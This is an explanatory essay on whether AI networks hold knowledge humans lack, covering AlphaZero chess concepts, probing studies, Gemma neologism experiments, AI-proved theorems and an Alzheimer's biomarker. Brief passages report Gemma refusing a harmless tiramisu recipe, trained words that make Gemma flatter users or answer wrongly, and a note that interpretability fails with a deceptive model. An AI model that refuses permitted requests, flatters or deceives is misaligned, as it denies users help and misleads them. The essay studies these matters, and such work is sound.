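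A candidate can pass three of the tests and still be worthless. For example, the network could use the microphone's buzz, which no journal would mention and which beekeepers could learn to hear. Only recordings from outside the original data would show that the buzz is unrelated to bees.

### Is there a reason to expect such knowledge?

The case that a network holds knowledge humans lack is easiest to make for systems that learn without human examples. Nothing in AlphaZero's self-play tied its concepts to those of human players. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo surprised the champion Lee Sedol and the commentators with the 37th move of its second game against him. According to Hewitt and colleagues, people have yet to understand the general idea behind that move.

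Networks can also learn from more data than any person could study, such as millions of protein sequences. A pattern that shows up only across the whole collection might be new to everyone. Similarly, if one field's journals report half of a connection and another's report the other half, a language model may have learned from both while no human has read both.

Superhuman performance doesn't prove that a system has knowledge that humans lack. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* lists three possible sources of such performance: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people don't have. Early chess programs relied on human knowledge and beat the best players by examining an enormous number of variations, so they may not have contained any new ideas.

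There are also reasons to doubt that language models hold such knowledge. They learn mostly from human text, and their training rewards them for predicting what a writer would put next, including mistakes. If a model learned something that writers don't know, using it could make its predictions worse. This argument is weaker for new links between known facts, since those facts are already in the text. It is also weaker for models trained further on problems with checkable answers, where the reward depends on being right.

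A network can learn shortcuts from any kind of data, so a feature that people have no name for may simply describe a quirk of the dataset. Its unfamiliarity alone is not evidence that the network holds knowledge that humans lack.

### Microscope AI

If a network does hold something new, people might learn it by looking inside. Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) gives his interpretation of the opinions of Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. In what Olah called "microscope AI", researchers would train a model to predict data, inspect what it had learned, and use those insights to decide what to do. The model itself would take no actions. A microscope version of Google Translate, for example, would give people access to the knowledge of language inside it instead of producing translations. Olah wasn't optimistic that such systems could compete with AI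 agents.

Olah also conjectured that very simple models are easy to understand, while somewhat larger ones are harder because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and represent confused versions instead. As models improved further, their concepts would become clearer. For example, Olah had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. Olah expected this trend to continue until models reached about human level, after which their concepts would stay crisp but become "quite alien".

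If this is right, the obstacle to learning from a very strong model is the human reader's limited understanding. An alien concept might be easy to detect and manipulate but still very hard to teach. However, the comparison between two image classifiers supports only the part of the conjecture about models below human level. Hubinger also suspected that the later decline assumes a reader without AI assistance, and that people with such assistance might continue to understand the concepts.

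### Does understanding the model explain the world?

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) object in *From Observation to Insight* that interpretability explains the model rather than the world. It is useful for science only if the network's internal workings resemble the process that produced the data, and a network can predict accurately without that resemblance.

A standard example from the philosophy of science shows why. When the sun is at 45°, a flagpole with a 10-metre shadow is 10 metres tall. A network could learn to calculate heights from shadows without error. Someone who inspected it would find a correct rule for calculating the height from the shadow, even though the height explains the shadow, not the other way round.

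Posner and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Vafa and others trained models on the orbits of planets. The models predicted the planets' paths accurately, but probing showed that they hadn't learned Newton's mechanics. Models of single cells have had similar trouble with the causes of gene activity. Posner and colleagues conclude that no one can extract an explanation after training if the model never formed one. They propose building models out of reusable mechanisms from the start, where a mechanism is a pair

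$$m = (\mathcal{V}, f)$$

of entities $\mathcal{V}$, such as planets with their masses and positions, and a process $f$ by which those entities change. The proposal is a blueprint, so it remains to be seen whether such models would discover more.

The objection is strong against claims that a feature explains something, but weaker against claims that it reveals a new fact. If the sound in the beehives predicts death in new places, beekeepers have learned something true and useful even though they don't know the mechanism. The orbit experiment shows that certain models failed to learn a known law, which doesn't mean that every model will fail. Probing, a form of interpretability, exposed the failure.

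Hu and colleagues take a position in between. They treat a mechanism found inside a model as a precise hypothesis about the outside world that needs support from evidence independent of the interpretability analysis, such as an experiment or a new dataset. In the hive example, researchers would learn from the network what to listen for, but they would still have to study the bees to test the hypothesis.

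### Do people need new words?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people can't understand AI with their existing vocabulary and should coin words for machine concepts. A good word has the right level of detail. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would rarely be useful, and a word as broad as "thing" conveys very little. A new word also reminds researchers that they may not yet understand the concept it names, which guards against reading human concepts into the machine.

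They answer several objections. One is that machine concepts will converge on human ones as models grow. They reply that this may have seemed true while models were catching up with people, but superhuman models will probably widen the gap. Another is that a complete map of a network's circuits would make new words unnecessary. They point out that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still don't meaningfully understand it.

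The most serious objection is that existing words can describe any concept if the description is long enough. Hewitt and colleagues grant that this may be so, but reply that long descriptions are unwieldy. Without the word "house", people would have to repeat its definition every time, and they couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good reason to coin words, but it supports a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. New words would make machine concepts easier to discuss and combine, but people might still be able to understand those concepts without them.

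The researchers also tried out the idea on Gemma, a family of Google models. They added a new token $w$ to the vocabulary and placed it in ordinary prompts, such as a request for "a $w$ answer". For each prompt $x$ they had a preferred response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$. They then trained only the new token's embedding $E_w$,

$$\min_{E_w}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\big],$$

with a loss $\mathcal{L}$ that falls as the preferred response becomes more likely than the rejected one. All other weights stayed fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the prompt doesn't contain the new word.

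One of the new words made Gemma vary its answers. Without it, when the researchers asked the model to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always chose 5 or 7. Even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target, whereas 10 random guesses have a 69% chance. With the word in the prompt, the guesses became much more varied.

Another new word was used to convey a concept from the machine to humans. Gemma rated its own answers, and the word was trained to stand for the ones it rated highly. When the word was used to request extremely "good" answers, Gemma wrote effusive prose that it rated 3.8 out of 5 on average. When the request was for answers that were extremely *not* good, the average fell to 3.2 and Gemma sometimes refused to answer. In one case it declined to give a tiramisu recipe, saying that cooking with hazardous ingredients isn't recommended. The word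 revealed something about Gemma's standards, although the difference in ratings is modest.

Later the same year, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked Gemma what its new words meant (*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, 2025). They trained words for seven known properties, then had Gemma answer a questionnaire about each word. A second model condensed the answers into a description. To test a description, they put it into the prompt in place of the word and measured how much of the intended change in behaviour it produced. On this scale, 0% is Gemma's normal behaviour and 100% is the behaviour shown in the training examples.

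| Intended behaviour | New word | Description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| answer in a single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| flatter the user | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| give wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| use the word "like" a lot | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Descriptions usually worked nearly as well as the words themselves, which supports the view that existing language is enough. But the researchers had chosen properties that people can easily describe, so the experiment provides little evidence about concepts that people don't have.

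Gemma suggested some odd synonyms, such as "lack" for the new word that stood for single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's responses fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never seen the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. Nobody seems to have known that "lack" works as a request for brevity. The discovery is true, new and transferable to another model, but it is only about how models use English.

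Another experiment came closer to a concept that has no human name. The researchers trained a new word to stand for answers that get a higher probability from a stronger Gemini model than an ordinary answer does. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the prompt used the new word, compared with 28% when it contained examples instead. People could now request these answers but still didn't know what the answers had in common, so they could control the concept without having learned it.

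The new words enter a model at its first layer, as part of the prompt. These experiments show how the whole network responds to them, but not whether the last layers, or any others, encode the corresponding concepts.

People could ask a model to teach them its concepts instead of coining words for those concepts. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) suggest a conversation in which the model tracks what its user understands and adapts its explanations. They would judge success by what the person learns. The approach depends on a cooperative model, so they consider it less suitable for high-stakes cases in which the model may be deceptive.

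### New theorems

AI systems have already produced knowledge that no human had. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed, and was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

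Six weeks earlier, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI had announced results from an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 open problems in this release, of which the model solved 63% completely and another 27% in special cases. For 42% of the results, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. One result, also checked in Lean, was that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model mostly proved general statements.

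Mathematics makes several of the tests unusually easy. A computer can check whether a proof is correct, and if mathematicians have long considered a famous problem open, that is good evidence that no one had solved it. The knowledge also appears in the output, so nobody needs a probe to find it.

Much of what is new in these proofs seems to be links between known ideas. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper on the zeta function proves a new sieve (a tool for counting numbers such as primes), but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite technique in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The technique replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, a different field.

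People also learn facts faster than ideas. Mathematicians can use the result about 7/8 straight away, even if they haven't understood the ideas in its 199-page proof. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the ideas in these papers, "if and when" they understand them.

None of this shows that the theorems were stored in the models' last layers. A person who knows how to multiply can work out on paper that 4,817 × 2,963 is 14,272,771 without having memorised it. A language model can likewise build on intermediate results it has written down. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result in the OpenAI release took about three hours of computing and, very roughly, 1 to 20 million tokens, with one forward pass per token. The result about 7/8 didn't come from the standard procedure and probably took far more.

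The weights must still contribute something, because a random sequence of steps would never lead to a proof. They may contain only standard mathematics and general reasoning skill, or they may contain a new skill, an instinct for promising approaches that no mathematician has. To find out which, researchers could test whether the decisive idea can be decoded from the late layers before the model writes anything, then remove it and see whether the proof fails. The published material doesn't allow this. OpenAI released the prompts for only ten of the proofs, along with condensed summaries of the model's attempts, so outsiders can't even trace where most of the ideas first appeared in the written reasoning.

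## Did AlphaZero's final layers hold chess ideas new to grandmasters?

Chess is a good place to look for knowledge humans lack, because players have been writing down their ideas for centuries and ratings measure strength fairly precisely. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess without training on human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched two of its late layers for concepts missing from human games. They tried to teach these concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Several of the same researchers had earlier studied whether AlphaZero's network holds the chess concepts people already have.

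### Human concepts in a self-taught network

For that earlier study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, the researchers took positions from 100,000 human games and calculated the value of each concept in each position. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine that scores positions using hand-written rules for features such as king safety. The researchers defined 116 more, including forks and pins. They trained linear probes on every layer of the trunk, at many points during AlphaZero's training. Each layer holds 16,384 numbers, so they penalised probes for using many of them. For concepts with a numerical value, they scored each probe by $r^2$, the fraction of variance it explained, where 1 is perfect.

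From step 64,000 of a million training steps onwards, probes on layer 10 predicted Stockfish's overall score with an $r^2$ above 0.75. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, and did so better in deeper layers. The network therefore seems to look at least one move ahead even without the search that AlphaZero normally uses to choose its moves.

Probe accuracy for other concepts, including threats in general and the difference in material between the two sides, peaked at an early layer and then dropped sharply. The researchers suggest that later layers use this information and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. The penalty on the probes may also have hidden some concepts, because a probe restricted to a few numbers does badly on a concept that the network spreads over the whole board. Concepts about pawns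 were among the hardest to decode.

In all 12 positions where a probe most overestimated Stockfish's score in White's favour, White could take Black's queen, often halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's scoring rules don't need to account for such captures because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle, so its network has to account for them. This disagreement has a simple explanation, but it shows that a probe's errors can reveal how a network differs from human-made rules.

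All these probes start from a concept that somebody has already defined. Schut and colleagues had to start from the network itself.

### Choosing the layers

The researchers treated a concept as a direction in a layer's representation space. To decide which layers to search, they ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. They stacked each layer's vectors into a matrix and calculated its rank, the number of independent directions the vectors span.

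| Layer | Rank, human games | Rank, AlphaZero's games | Highest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 (end of the trunk) | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 (value head) | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 (value head) | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 (policy head) | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

Schut and colleagues searched layers 19 and 23 because AlphaZero's games span more directions there than human games do, about 5% more at layer 19 and 3.5% more at layer 23. They also expected late layers to hold more complex concepts and to influence the choice of move more. The comparison leaves out the earlier trunk layers, so it doesn't show whether the last layers hold more unfamiliar content than the middle ones.

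AlphaZero's games are longer than human games and might contain a wider variety of positions, which could explain the difference in rank in the later layers. Schut and colleagues think it doesn't, because the input has a slightly lower rank for AlphaZero's games. But the later layers compute nonlinear functions of the input, so two sets of positions with the same input rank can have different ranks in those layers.

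Suppose a layer takes two numbers, passes both on, and appends a third, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The positions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have rank 2 before and after this layer. Adding the position $(1,1)$ leaves the input rank at 2, but the layer's vectors are now $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$, which have rank 3. The extra direction means that the second set of games contains a combination of circumstances that the first lacks. This combination could involve a new idea or a familiar one that people seldom get to use.

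### From a search tree to a concept

AlphaZero usually chooses its move by running a Monte Carlo tree search, which uses the network's move probabilities and values to explore possible continuations, instead of playing the move that its policy head ranks first. Schut and colleagues compared the search's preferred line of play with worse lines from the same search. If a concept underlies the preferred line, the concept's direction should be stronger in that line's positions than in those of the worse lines.

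Let $z_t^+$ be the layer's vector after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ the vector after $t$ moves of a worse one. The concept is the vector $v$ that solves

$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+ \ge v\cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t\le T.$$

Here $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$. Minimising it sets most entries to zero, so the concept depends on only a few of the layer's numbers. As written, every inequality is satisfied by $v=0$, so in practice the left side has to exceed the right by some positive margin.

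For example, with a margin of 1 and two moves, suppose the preferred line gives the vectors $(3,1,0)$ and $(4,0,1)$, and the worse line gives $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,2,1)$. The differences are $(2,0,0)$ and $(3,-2,0)$. The first difference requires the first entry of $v$ to be at least ½, and $v=(½,0,0)$ satisfies both inequalities, so it is the solution, and the concept is whatever the first entry represents.

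Some plans work by preventing something, and for those Schut and colleagues reversed the inequality. They compared each preferred line with several worse ones that branched off at different moves, and ignored pairs that the search rated about equally. To find advanced ideas, they used positions where two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the weaker.

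A vector that separates two lines of play is easy to find in a space with 16,384 dimensions. One always exists if the differences between the lines are linearly independent, which is likely when the vector must satisfy far fewer inequalities than there are dimensions. The vector is therefore weak evidence of a concept until it also separates good from bad lines in other positions. Schut and colleagues searched for such positions, which they call the concept's prototypes. But consecutive positions in a line differ by only a few pieces, so a vector that passes the test at one move will often pass at the next, and some prototypes may fit by chance.

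### The teachability filter

Many of the vectors described familiar concepts or worked in only one position. The first filter kept those that another network could learn from examples:

1. Choose an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student. It should pick the same best move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's prototypes.
2. Train the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes.
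3. Test it on the remaining prototypes.
4. Compare it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. For the concepts that remained, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes improved the student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play training would have.

Students trained on prototypes improved more than those trained on random positions, even when tested on random positions. At least part of what they learned was therefore useful well beyond the concept. The prototypes may be good training for chess in general, perhaps because AlphaZero's choices in them are clearer or more instructive than usual. The human players may also have learned general chess skills from them.

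### The novelty score

The second filter compared each concept with the directions that are prominent in each set of games. A singular value decomposition of the human matrix gives a list of directions $u_1^h, u_2^h, \dots$ at right angles to one another, ordered by how much of the data they account for. AlphaZero's matrix gives another list, $u_1^a, u_2^a, \dots$. The novelty score measures how much better the first $k$ directions from AlphaZero's games can rebuild $v$:

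$$\text{novelty}_k(v) = \min_{\beta}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^k \beta_i u_i^h\Big\|^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^k \gamma_i u_i^a\Big\|^2.$$

Suppose the space has three dimensions and $v=(0.6,\,0,\,0.8)$. From most to least prominent, the axes are 1, 2, 3 in human games and 3, 1, 2 in AlphaZero's games.

| Directions used ($k$) | Error with human directions | Error with AlphaZero's directions | Novelty score |
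|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error at every $k$ they tried. This filter removed another 27.1%, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates survived both filters.

In the example, $v$ passes when $k$ is 1 or 2, although all three human directions together rebuild it perfectly. A positive score can therefore mean that a direction is less prominent in human games, even if it occurs in them. Both sets of vectors come from AlphaZero's network, so the score compares two collections of games as this network represents them. It doesn't measure what people know, so an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get to play could count as novel.

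Schut and colleagues measured novelty numerically because judgements about what is new in chess are subjective. A complex new idea will resemble known ones, such as sacrificing material for long-term advantage, and any description of it has to use words that people already associate with old ideas. The measure avoids arguments about wording, but it doesn't show whether the players would find the ideas new.

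### Teaching four world champions

Each grandmaster first tried to solve a set of puzzles made from prototypes, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first or last phase at random and never told the players which puzzles belonged to the same concept. Each phase usually had four puzzles per concept. Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts that none of the others studied.

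| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

(Schut and colleagues give the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, which would fit 7 of 16.)

In one opening puzzle, White has to decide where to put a bishop. The grandmaster moved it to e3, a natural square that develops the piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. White seems to have spent an extra move to reach the same square.

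The pawn on h6 matters four moves later, when Black attacks White's queen and White gives it up for a knight and a bishop. By the usual count, White loses 9 points of material and gains 6. White then continues to develop, with no immediate follow-up, but is still better because the pawn move weakened the protection of Black's king. If the pawn were still on its original square, White would be losing.

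Another puzzle for the same concept looks very different. White makes a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king, which is meant to gain space and open the position. The grandmaster called the queen move "useful" but the plan "not natural". This player solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the lesson and two of four after it.

Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, often by improving piece placement. They admit that it isn't immediately clear what the two positions share. They also fitted a graph relating the discovered concepts to known ones, which linked this concept to gaining space and recapturing pieces. The players knew the individual elements but were surprised by how AlphaZero combined them. The concept therefore looks more like a new combination of known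 ideas than an entirely new idea.

### How strong is the evidence?

The study's main weakness is its small number of puzzles. The first grandmaster solved none at the start, so this player's score could not fall, and it accounts for 5 of the 11 additional puzzles solved. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. If the lessons had no effect and each of the ten changes was equally likely to be an improvement or a decline, at least eight would be improvements about 5% of the time.

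Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. Such a small standard error is hard to get from their counts. The most even way for eight gains and two losses to add up to 11 puzzles is five gains of 2, three gains of 1 and two losses of 1. Even then, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.32, so the average gain is at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero. This is still some evidence of improvement, but much weaker than a gain of seven standard errors would be.

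Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary and a proof of concept. They wanted players at the limit of human knowledge, who are few and have little time to spare. They gave each player different concepts to test more of them, since no one could tell in advance which ones people would be able to learn.

A larger study would also need a comparison group. The student networks had one, but no grandmaster studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. The players may have learned only that the surprising move is often the right answer in this test. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but argue that top players should be less open to such priming than weaker players because they routinely look for non-obvious ideas. That is plausible, but these players still missed three-quarters of the puzzles at first, and a few hours of studying AlphaZero's solutions may have taught them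 what kind of move to look for. The student networks' improvement on random positions also suggests that such lessons can teach more than one particular concept.

The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. In one position, most players would attack Black's king with a rook, while AlphaZero moves its queen back to the first rank and regroups on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues say this is the only plan that keeps White's advantage, so agreement with AlphaZero is a fair test there. But in a position with several good moves, a player could find an excellent move and get no credit, or learn to predict AlphaZero's choices without playing any better. An independent engine could resolve both problems by measuring how much each answer improves or worsens the position.

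It is also hard to say how much of each concept belongs to the network rather than the search. Schut and colleagues used the search because it and the network together determine AlphaZero's moves. But the search had already found the good moves before the researchers read the network's vectors for the resulting positions. A direction that is stronger along the preferred line might represent the plan, or only its results, such as having more space. The concept can be decoded from the late layers in either case, but showing that the network uses it would require an intervention, such as ablating the direction.

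Some evidence suggests that chess networks can represent future moves without a search. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that in 2024, Jenner and others found a learned look-ahead computation in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends this work to a 15-layer version of Leela's policy network, which receives one position and computes a probability for every legal move in a single forward pass. A late layer could therefore hold at least part of a plan, but the results for Leela don't show whether AlphaZero's network holds the plans the grandmasters studied.

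### Do human concepts disappear in deep layers?

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, draw a more dramatic conclusion about late layers. They studied a chess transformer with 270 million parameters and 18 layers that plays at grandmaster level without search. Its input is a position written as a string of characters, followed by a token for a possible move. They trained probes on layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 to detect six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (squares deep in the opponent's half where a knight is hard to drive away).

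In the early layers, the best probes were right about 80–85% of the time for well-defined concepts. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65%, and guessing would score 50%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the layers close to the decision represent chess in an "alien" way, and that the representations useful for winning diverge from human thinking.

They also built a set of 240 expert-labelled positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places and so makes memorised openings useless. When they trained probes on standard chess and tested them on these positions, accuracy for knight outposts fell from 84% to 72% with one method and from 80% to 68% with another. They take this drop as a sign that the model relies on memorised patterns. The model plays Chess960 at close to amateur level, which fits that explanation. But probes trained only on Chess960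 positions often did even worse, possibly because they had too little data. With 40 positions per concept and a fifth set aside for testing, each probe had only 32 positive examples to learn from.

Probe accuracy may fall between layers 2 and 15 more because the late layers prepare the model's output than because they hold concepts unknown to humans. Two of the three probing methods read only the vector at the move token, which the model uses to calculate that move's probability. As in a language model, training shapes the late vectors at this position for the output. Once the model has computed how good the move is, this vector no longer has to record a concept such as a knight outpost separately. The concept could still be present at other tokens.

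The third method reads all 79 tokens, and its accuracy also falls with depth. But it does worse than the other two even in early layers, where their results show that the information is available. In principle, this probe could match the linear classifier by giving all the weight to the move token, so its lower accuracy must come from the difficulty of training it. Its low accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent.

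Threats and material become harder to decode in AlphaZero's later layers, but mate threats become easier, so the network doesn't show a general loss of human concepts. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, AlphaZero represents the bishop pair (having both bishops) most clearly in the middle to late layers. Whether human concepts seem to fade may depend on which ones researchers choose and on what the later layers still need for choosing a move.

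A layer that contained none of the six human concepts might still hold only familiar ideas, such as a rating of the move. To show that it holds an unfamiliar concept, someone would have to find the concept and test it, as Schut and colleagues tried to do.

### What Leela's late features represent

Newer work on Leela Chess Zero gives more direct evidence about what late layers contain. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced Leela's feed-forward and attention blocks with sparse approximations, which compute each block's output from a small number of active features. Leela keeps one vector for each of the 64 squares, so a feature can be active on particular squares. The researchers described features in words and tested the descriptions with rules. In the table, precision is the share of a feature's activations that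 fit its description, and recall is the share of fitting cases in which the feature is active.

| Layer | Where the feature is active | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | on an opposing knight | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | on an opposing piece that a pawn can capture | 97% | 87% |
| 13 | on a square from which the player's queen or rook could give check | 65% | 75% |
| 14 | on the square to which the predicted move goes | 99% | 79% |
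| 14 | on every square, when the network rates the position above 0.8 | 90% | 42% |

The features at layer 14 describe the chosen move and the value of the position, which are what the network has to output. Lin and colleagues also found that the important information for a move gradually collects on the squares the piece leaves and moves to, which matches how the policy head reads the final vectors. Both findings support the formatting explanation. Tactical ideas that any chess player would recognise are still present at layer 13, so the change may come very late, as it did in Claude.

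The list can't rule out unfamiliar concepts, since Lin and colleagues chose features that they could describe. They also asked three chess players to rate how consistently each feature responded to the same kind of thing. The average rating out of 5 was 4.2 for features from the feed-forward blocks, 3.7 for features from the attention blocks, and 2.1 for ordinary neurons. Most of the rated features therefore seem to follow patterns that people can recognise, but the ratings don't measure whether those patterns are new to chess players.

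One example from Leela's network shows that not every difference from human thinking is superior knowledge. In a position where White can checkmate in one move with the queen, the network gives that move a probability of only 29%, compared with 36% for a pawn capture and 26% for a different queen move. Lin and colleagues traced the low probability to features that overestimate the defensive importance of White's pawn on g2. Someone who found these features but missed the checkmate might mistake them for a subtle idea about defence.

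## What have the late layers of scientific models taught researchers?

The chess study counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. Scientific models describe things that exist outside the model, such as blood, proteins and planets, so researchers can check what they find in the model against new patients, other databases or known laws.

### An Alzheimer's classifier that relies on fragment length

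Dying cells release short pieces of DNA, called cell-free DNA, into the blood. Some of this DNA carries methyl groups, which are chemical tags that affect which genes are active. Their pattern differs between cell types. Prima Mente, a company that develops blood tests for brain diseases, trained a 7-billion-parameter model called Pleiades on DNA sequences that include these tags. The training data contained 1.9 trillion tokens, each standing for one DNA letter or one methyl group. Pleiades learned first to predict the next token and then to reconstruct sequences.

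Prima Mente trained a separate classifier to detect Alzheimer's disease from Pleiades' last-layer vectors for DNA fragments from 81 people, about half of them patients. The classifier combines the vectors of all fragments from each region of the genome, then combines the regions into a single vector for the person, which it uses to make its prediction.

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published with Prima Mente in January 2026, describes how researchers worked out what this classifier relies on. Probes they trained on the last layer of Pleiades recovered a fragment's methylation and length well, and its position in the genome less well. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and used gradient attribution, which estimates each feature's contribution from the derivatives of the prediction. Nine features accounted for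 most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

The last layer predictably reflects length, since a transformer processes a fragment token by token and has access to each token's position. The weak result for genomic position may not matter to the classifier, which already groups the fragments by region. The researchers were surprised that the classifier used length so heavily, because earlier work on Alzheimer's had concentrated on methylation and they had expected it to dominate. *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease*, for example, compared methylation in cell-free DNA from 35 patients and 35 healthy people and found 102 positions associated with the disease.

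### A test without the network

Goodfire and Prima Mente then tested whether fragment length could predict the disease without Pleiades. They calculated seven simple measures, such as the median length and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 genome regions, which gave 2,478 candidates. They replaced each value with its rank among the same person's regions, so the measures describe where in the genome a person's fragments are relatively short, rather than whether they are short overall. If poor storage shortened all of someone's fragments equally, the ranks would stay the same.

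The researchers drew 100 random resamples of the 81 people and kept the 11 measures that their selection procedure chose in at least 90 of the resamples. They fitted a logistic regression to these measures and tested it on 25 people from a separate cohort, OPTIMA, which differed in age and in how doctors had diagnosed the disease. They repeated the procedure with two other kinds of measures and with a combination of all three kinds.

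| Measures | AUROC in the separate cohort | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| all three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Here AUROC is the share of patient–control pairs in which the patient gets the higher score (guessing would give 0.5). If the 25 people were 12 patients and 13 controls, they would form 156 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean about 122 were in the right order. If one patient dropped from the top of the ranking to the bottom, the AUROC would fall by 0.08.

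That is why the intervals are wide. The data are compatible with a test that barely beats guessing (0.56) and with an excellent one (0.95). They also don't firmly establish that length works better than methylation, because the difference of 0.23 is only about 1.4 standard errors if we treat the two results as independent. Both classifiers scored the same people, so a paired comparison would be more informative.

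The separate cohort is essential because, with 2,478 candidate measures and only 81 people, some measures will separate patients from controls by luck. Resampling the same 81 people can't reveal this, since a chance pattern in the group tends to reappear in its resamples. An AUROC of 0.78 on new people is harder to explain as luck, though the lower end of the interval is not far above chance.

The researchers also applied their final classifier to people with Parkinson's disease, where it scored 0.51, so it doesn't seem to detect brain disease in general. It could still be detecting an artefact of how laboratories collected the Alzheimer's samples, since the Parkinson's data might not contain that artefact. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may predict the diagnosis because of a confounder rather than the disease, and that finding a biological mechanism would take experiments.

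Both companies have a commercial interest in the result. Prima Mente develops diagnostic tests, and Goodfire sells this kind of analysis. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection* presents the work as a customer story and names the platform that Prima Mente used.

Goodfire said in January that validation in larger cohorts was under way, but neither company seems to have published the results. In *Prima Mente Unlocks Early-Stage Alzheimer's Diagnostics with Epigenome Model*, the trade magazine GEN reports that Prima Mente is running a clinical study of Pleiades at 15 sites in the UK. It also gives a success rate of 89% for detecting early-stage Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, or 97% when combined with protein markers. These figures are for Pleiades, so they don't validate the 11 length measures.

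A fragment-length test for Alzheimer's would also have to compete with existing blood tests. The FDA cleared the first in May 2025 and had cleared four by September 2026, according to Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer's* (2026). The first measures proteins linked to the disease.

### A known property with a new use

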